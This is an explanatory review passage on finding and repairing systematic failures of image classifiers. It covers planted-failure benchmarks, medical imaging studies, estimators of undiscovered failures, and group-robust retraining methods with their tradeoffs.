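As the number of failures in a model rose from one to three, all four methods found a smaller share of them and returned more false alarms. The discovery rate also generally fell with more failures on photographs. In that setting, Domino did better than PlaneSpot on models with one broad failure but worse on models with several. Testing only models with one failure could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong method. Plumb and colleagues make this criticism of Domino's framework, although Yu and colleagues report that many of the framework's public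 settings contain more than one planted slice.

Narrow failures are harder to find than broad ones. In SpotCheck, each attribute added to the definition of a failure roughly halves the number of images that fit it. Every method except Spotlight found fewer failures as the number of attributes rose from five to seven. On photographs, all four methods found failures such as "elephants with people" less often than ones such as "zebras". This weakness is serious because average accuracy is least likely to reveal narrow failures.

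All four methods also had more trouble finding failures that depended on one type of attribute, whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Domino and Barlow, which take their features from a different network, were more sensitive to the type of attribute than PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the tested model's own features.

A method's settings can matter as much as its design. These are discovery rates on the 20 models that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning:

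| Method | Setting | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum group size of 0.5% of the data | 0.49 |
| | 1% | 0.88 |
| | 2% | 0.88 |
| | 4% | 0.48 |
| Barlow | Decision tree with up to 3 levels | 0.07 |
| | 7 levels | 0.36 |
| | 11 levels | 0.48 |

Barlow found almost none of the planted failures when limited to three levels. SpotCheck is an unusually hard test for short rules because each failure combines at least five attributes, but the result suggests that keeping rules short can greatly reduce the share of failures a method finds.

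Spotlight has the same average at its 1% and 2% settings, but the settings differ in how well they find narrow and broad failures. There may be no single best setting for a model that has both.

Engineers with a real model have no known failures to tune on, so they have to guess the method's settings. Eyuboglu and colleagues changed Domino's settings from 25 groups and γ = 10 to 30 groups and γ = 20 for the necktie detector, and to 60 groups and γ = 40 when they searched a standard ImageNet classifier for failures on cars. Nobody can tell whether the last choice was the best, because nobody knows all the ways that classifier fails on cars. Engineers can run a method with several settings and combine the results, but then they have more false alarms to rule out.

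### Tests on medical images

Most of these tests use classifiers, but many medical models outline an organ or a tumour instead, a task called segmentation. In *SEG4SEG*, Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026) sort the possible causes of systematic segmentation errors into categories. They then adapt slice discovery methods to segmentation and test them on four types of planted failure and two real ones, with explicit criteria for success. They conclude that the adapted methods can identify systematic errors without manual labels. However, researchers already knew about the real failures as well as the planted ones.

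In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested for planted failures and then looked for unknown ones. Their model detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. For the planted test, they added two marks to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made each mark more common in patients with enlarged hearts. A simplified version of Domino separated all four combinations of the marks. When the team grouped the images by only one mark, as an engineer who knew about only that mark would, they missed much larger performance gaps caused by the other.

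They then searched the original X-rays, which come with unusually detailed records of patients and scans. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 groups that the method found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups that the team defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and direction of view.

This comparison probably overstates what the method discovered, because the method can use the model's predictions to form the groups. In the worst group, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost every image, and about 61% of the patients had one, so its accuracy was also about 61%. The group may be little more than a set of images that the model labeled positive, which would include many false positives even if the images had nothing else in common. Bissoto and colleagues found no other characteristic that the images shared.

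The same caution applies to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an earlier study by members of the same team. It reports a group of 738 skin lesions that an analysis based on recorded attributes had missed, and on which a classifier was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were positive cases, so these figures are consistent with a group made up mostly of false alarms.

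Two other groups in the X-ray study consisted mainly of images taken from the side and had similar recorded attributes, yet the model was 91% accurate on one and 85% on the other. Something missing from the records may explain the difference. The model detected only 22% of the enlarged hearts in another group, which had no strong link to any recorded attribute. That group could be a failure that nobody has named or a set of images with nothing in common, and the records aren't enough to tell which.

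### Why planted failures are a limited test

Researchers need a label for each failure they plant, so tests that use planted failures start from a predefined list of attributes. Domino's framework uses CelebA's 40 attributes, ImageNet's class hierarchy and the conditions labelled on X-rays, and the COCO test uses the names of objects. A high score shows that a method can rediscover failures that people have already named, but it gives little evidence about failures that nobody could name, which are the main reason to use a method that needs no list.

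This circularity can also affect which method scores best. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so its embedding is likely to separate attributes that people often write about. A method that uses CLIP may therefore do better on planted failures than on failures caused by a subtle difference between two scanners.

SpotCheck reduces the problem by using pictures with few attributes, but Plumb and colleagues point out that even these simple pictures have an unlimited number of other properties one could calculate. When they added one, the position of the square, failures became harder for every method to find. This is only one example, but it suggests that scores based on an ordinary list of attributes may overstate how well a method finds failures involving attributes not on the list.

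Planted failures may also differ from natural ones in how the model learns them. SpotCheck's networks get nearly every image in a planted failure wrong because all the training labels for those images are wrong. Plumb and colleagues tried gentler methods on another 50 sets of planted failures:

| How they planted the failures | Sets that the network learned |
|---|---|
| Half of the labels wrong | 36 of 50 |
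| 30% of the labels wrong | 5 of 50 |
| No training images of that kind | 0 of 50 |

Even when the training set contained none of these images, the networks recognised squares in them. Real failures often involve images that are rare or missing in training, so SpotCheck does not test that cause directly. The result for 30% wrong labels may also help explain why some slices in Domino's public collection are not failures, since its mislabelled slices have at most 30% wrong labels.

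Real failures are also often partial. The chest X-ray model that relied on drains still detected many collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. A method that finds groups with near-zero accuracy could easily miss a smaller drop in accuracy like this one.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Using a discovery rate to estimate the number of failures in a real model assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has shown. Under that assumption, if PlaneSpot finds 48% of planted failures in photographs and an engineer confirms 12 real ones with it, the model would have about 25 in total.

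Statisticians have another approach that needs no planted failures. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. For a model's failures, the formula would be

chance that the next image fails for a new reason ≈ reasons seen exactly once ÷ images tested

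The number of failure causes seen exactly once indicates how often new ones are still appearing. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays, finds 300 errors, and has experts sort them by cause. If 15 causes appear exactly once, the chance that the next X-ray produces an error with a new cause is about 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%. About 15 in 300 further errors, or one in 20, would have a cause the experts had not seen.

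A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

If five causes appear exactly twice, the estimate is 15² ÷ 10, or at least 22 unseen causes. The hospital could therefore be close to knowing the causes of most of its errors and still be unaware of many rare causes.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on how accurately experts sort the errors by cause. Experts can count only the causes they recognise, so they would either leave out errors with no visible explanation or assign them to the wrong cause. The images must also be a random sample of those the model will be used on. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (2018), which uses similar methods to estimate how many kinds of example are missing from training data, notes that no single estimator works well in all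 settings.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to conditions that a system has seen, but too rarely. It estimates how much of the system's work will fall under conditions with less data than an engineer considers necessary. This can show where there is too little testing, but it doesn't estimate undiscovered failures, because a model may do well under a rare condition and badly under a common one.

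Software engineers have studied a similar problem, the chance that a user will meet a defect that testers missed, which is the subject of *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026). One technique they use is capture–recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. Two searches look for failures independently, and the overlap gives an estimate of the total:

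total failures ≈ (found by the first search × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If one search finds 20 confirmed failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the two searches have found 25 different failures, so about five remain to be found.

Bissoto and colleagues repeated their search with an embedding from BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text. Both searches returned a group linked to pacemakers, but only the search with BiomedCLIP returned groups linked to lung diseases. One could estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between the searches, but someone would have to decide when two groups show the same failure. The searches are also not independent, because both use the same clustering method and the same predictions. If they tend to find the same easy-to-find failures, the overlap will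 be too large and the estimated total too low.

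## Repairing a model without human group labels

Engineers can test automatically found groups by using them to repair a model. If retraining on these groups improves the model's performance on the images it fails on as much as retraining on human-labelled groups does, engineers can do without the human labels, at least for repair.

### What each repair requires

| Response | What engineers need to know |
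|---|---|
| Give the group more weight in training | Which training images belong to it |
| Collect more images of the same kind | A description that people or a model can apply to new images |
| Edit the training images | Which attribute to change, and how to change it without altering the object |
| Restrict the model's use | A description that people can check without knowing the right answer, and the error rate |

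The first response needs only a cluster, even if no one has named it. Restricting the model's use is the most demanding response, because the affected cases must be identifiable before the diagnosis is known. For example, a hospital cannot exclude X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, because it needs the model to find out whether a lung has collapsed. It could send every X-ray without a drain to a radiologist, but that would include most healthy patients.

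### Training on the worst group

Instead of the average loss over all images, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest:

minimise over the network's weights: max over groups *g* of [ average loss on the training images in *g* ]

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that shifts training effort toward groups with higher loss and takes about as long as ordinary training. At each update, the algorithm multiplies each group's share of the effort by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal shares and their losses stay at 2 and 0.1. With η = 0.1, the first group's share rises to 55% after one update and 87% after ten.

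Group DRO alone does little to improve a large network's accuracy on its worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The network can memorise them all, and once every group's training loss is close to zero, group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst group of new images was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, raised it to 86.7% with group DRO and lowered it to 37.8% with ordinary training. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

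Showing the network every group equally often is simpler than group DRO and works nearly as well. In a broader search over settings, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing the groups. Group DRO also lowered average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA.

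### Found groups compared with human labels

GEORGE runs group DRO on the clusters it finds within each class. LADDER instead uses attributes that a language model proposes. It labels held-out images as having or lacking each attribute, picks a balanced set, and retrains only the classifier's last layer, once per attribute. For a new image, it uses the last layer retrained for the attribute that best matches the image. This adapts deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses human labels to balance the held-out images.

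Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tests two more recent methods. ShortcutProbe, from 2025, needs class labels on held-out images but no group labels. Alavi's own method, MD-PEEL, has models name what distinguishes the classifier's mistakes, such as the background, and then edits the training images to change it. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Experiments by | Training | Human group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
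|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary | No | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| | Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Sohoni and colleagues | Ordinary | No | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| | GEORGE | No | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Ordinary | No | 69.1% | 62.2% |
| | LADDER | No | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| | Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| | DFR | Yes | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| Alavi | Ordinary | No | 74.1% | 44.8% |
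| | ShortcutProbe | No | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| | MD-PEEL, generated edits | No | 80.0% | 42.8% |
| | Group DRO | Yes | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| | DFR | Yes | 92.2% | 89.9% |

GEORGE's clusters are clearly worse than human labels. Sohoni and colleagues got 89.3% on CelebA when they ran group DRO with human labels, and GEORGE achieved only about a quarter of that improvement. With the BiT embedding, which gave a much purer cluster of blond men, GEORGE reached 87.3%, so good enough groups can replace the labels, at least on this dataset. Over all four datasets, human labels cut the worst group's error rate by 51% on average, more than twice GEORGE's 22%.

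Retraining doesn't help with some groups, even when the group labels are perfect. On skin lesions that had required a biopsy, the AUC was 0.875 with ordinary training, 0.876 with GEORGE and 0.875 with human labels. Those lesions are probably just hard to classify, and an engineer would need better images or a different model to improve the result.

On both benchmarks, LADDER did about as well as methods that use human labels. Its lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is weak evidence that it is better, since Sagawa and colleagues got the same 91.4% from group DRO and Alavi got 92.2% from DFR. The medical results are more impressive. On collapsed lungs without a drain, Ghosh and colleagues used LADDER to raise accuracy from 60.3% to 76.2%, compared with 71.1% for group DRO. On one set of mammograms, accuracy on abnormal cases without calcifications rose from 45.6% to 82.5%, compared with 68.1%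 for the best method with human labels. But researchers already knew about all these failures, so the results provide little evidence about repairing one that is hard to put into words.

ShortcutProbe came close to group DRO on Waterbirds but had no effect on one version of Spawrious, a test collection in which each class usually appears in a particular kind of location. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 55.1%, while group DRO with human labels reached 80.1%.

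MD-PEEL shows that correctly identifying a failure doesn't guarantee a repair. It identified the background as the problem on Waterbirds and reached 93.5% using the benchmark's own program for swapping backgrounds. With an image generator it reached only 80.0%, largely because many of the edits didn't change the type of background. Edits that damage the object are more harmful. In a related test, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited images but kept the old label, and worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

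### Group labels used for tuning

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, trains a network briefly, gives more weight to the images the network got wrong, and trains again. The training needs no group labels, but researchers usually tune the method on validation images that have them.

| Use of group labels | Methods |
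|---|---|
| For training | Group DRO |
| On held-out images only | JTT, DFR, AFR, SPARE, CnC, EIIL |
| None | GEORGE, ExMap, LADDER |

This classification draws on those in Alavi and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), and on Ghosh and colleagues' description of LADDER. It reflects how the methods are commonly used more than what the algorithms require, since Alavi ran EIIL and SPARE without group labels.

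Tuning can matter as much as the method. GEORGE stops training when accuracy on its worst cluster is highest, which gave 76.2% on Waterbirds. When Sohoni and colleagues used the true groups to choose the stopping point, the same method reached 83.8%. It reached 83.3% without labels when they gave more weight to rare kinds of images in the validation set, although the people who built that set knew which images were rare.

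A repaired model can also look better on groups discovered by clustering than on the true groups. On CelebA, retraining raised accuracy on GEORGE's worst cluster from 56.7% to 70.8%, and accuracy on the true worst group from 40.3% to 53.7%. The gains were similar, but an engineer who saw only the clusters would overestimate the final worst-group accuracy by 17 points.

Published comparisons often hide this problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses each method's final model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital without group labels couldn't choose a model this way and should expect worse results. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 87.2% in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments but 49.8% in Alavi's, which used the same optimiser for every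 method and the model from the last round of training. Differences in tuning are a likely reason for the gap.

Tuning with automatically found labels can fail altogether. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried this with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. On the Follicles dataset, choosing a model with these labels was about as arbitrary as picking one at random. SpRAy may have found a different shortcut from the one under test, but even the true labels were unreliable for choosing a model on this dataset.

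### Collecting images that match a failing slice

HiBug2's descriptions allow a different repair. Chen and colleagues used its attributes to tag a pool of new images and added those that matched the slices with the lowest performance. They compared this with HiBug, the earlier version, and with adding the same number of random images:

| Images added | Classifying bears (accuracy) | Locating joints (average precision) | Detecting objects (mean average precision) |
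|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| Chosen with HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| Chosen with HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

For the bear classifier, random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 percentage points gained, so most of the improvement came from having more data. The choice of images mattered much more for object detection, where random images hardly helped. These gains are averages over whole test sets, and Chen and colleagues do not report whether performance on the failing slices improved. They also did not compare their images with ones that people chose using their own list of attributes.

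### When one repair makes another failure worse

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one known shortcut, but a real model may rely on several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a city car or a country car (such as a truck) pasted onto a city or country background, beside a city or country object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, and both mismatch it in only 0.25%.

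The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses on mismatched images, compared with its accuracy on the usual mix:

| Training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

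Training with background labels reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by mismatched objects. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 69.1% on pictures where only the object is mismatched, such as a city car next to a cow.

Alavi explains this with a simplified model that adds evidence for the correct class and subtracts evidence against it. The car has a weight of 2, the background 2 and the object 3. For a city car on a city street next to a cow, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the network is right. If a repair removes the background's contribution, which had been offsetting the cow's, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the network is wrong. When the background and object are both mismatched, the same repair raises the total from 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 to −1. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, but it can lower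 accuracy on others. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, and an engineer who tracked only the worst group would have approved the repair.

The side effect can be smaller. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Removing the model's reliance on backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

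Finding the groups automatically does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues tested JTT, which uses an early version of the network to find difficult images. When that version had trained for one pass through the data, the loss from mismatched objects rose from 11.2 to 13.3 points. When it had trained for two, the loss from mismatched backgrounds rose from 15.3 to 23.3. The network learns the background first and the object later, so its early mistakes point mainly to one shortcut at a time.

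The evidence is weaker on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that networks use a watermark to recognise cartons, because many training images of cartons have one. Adding a watermark to carton images raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, and by 36 when the network had been trained on images with altered textures to make it rely less on texture. That 6-point difference amounts to three of the 50 test images of cartons.

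Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate last layer for each shortcut and combine the layers' outputs. This cut the losses on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires engineers to know every shortcut in advance. Alavi's model suggests that a complete list isn't always necessary, because the network classifies every group correctly once the object outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. But nobody can measure the total strength of shortcuts they haven't found. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts.

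An engineer with an incomplete list of failures should therefore search again after each repair. In one of Alavi's runs, MD-PEEL found the watermark only in a second search, after it had dealt with the background. The engineer should also compare the old and new models on every known group, including those the old model handled well, and look for a pattern among the images that only the new model gets wrong.
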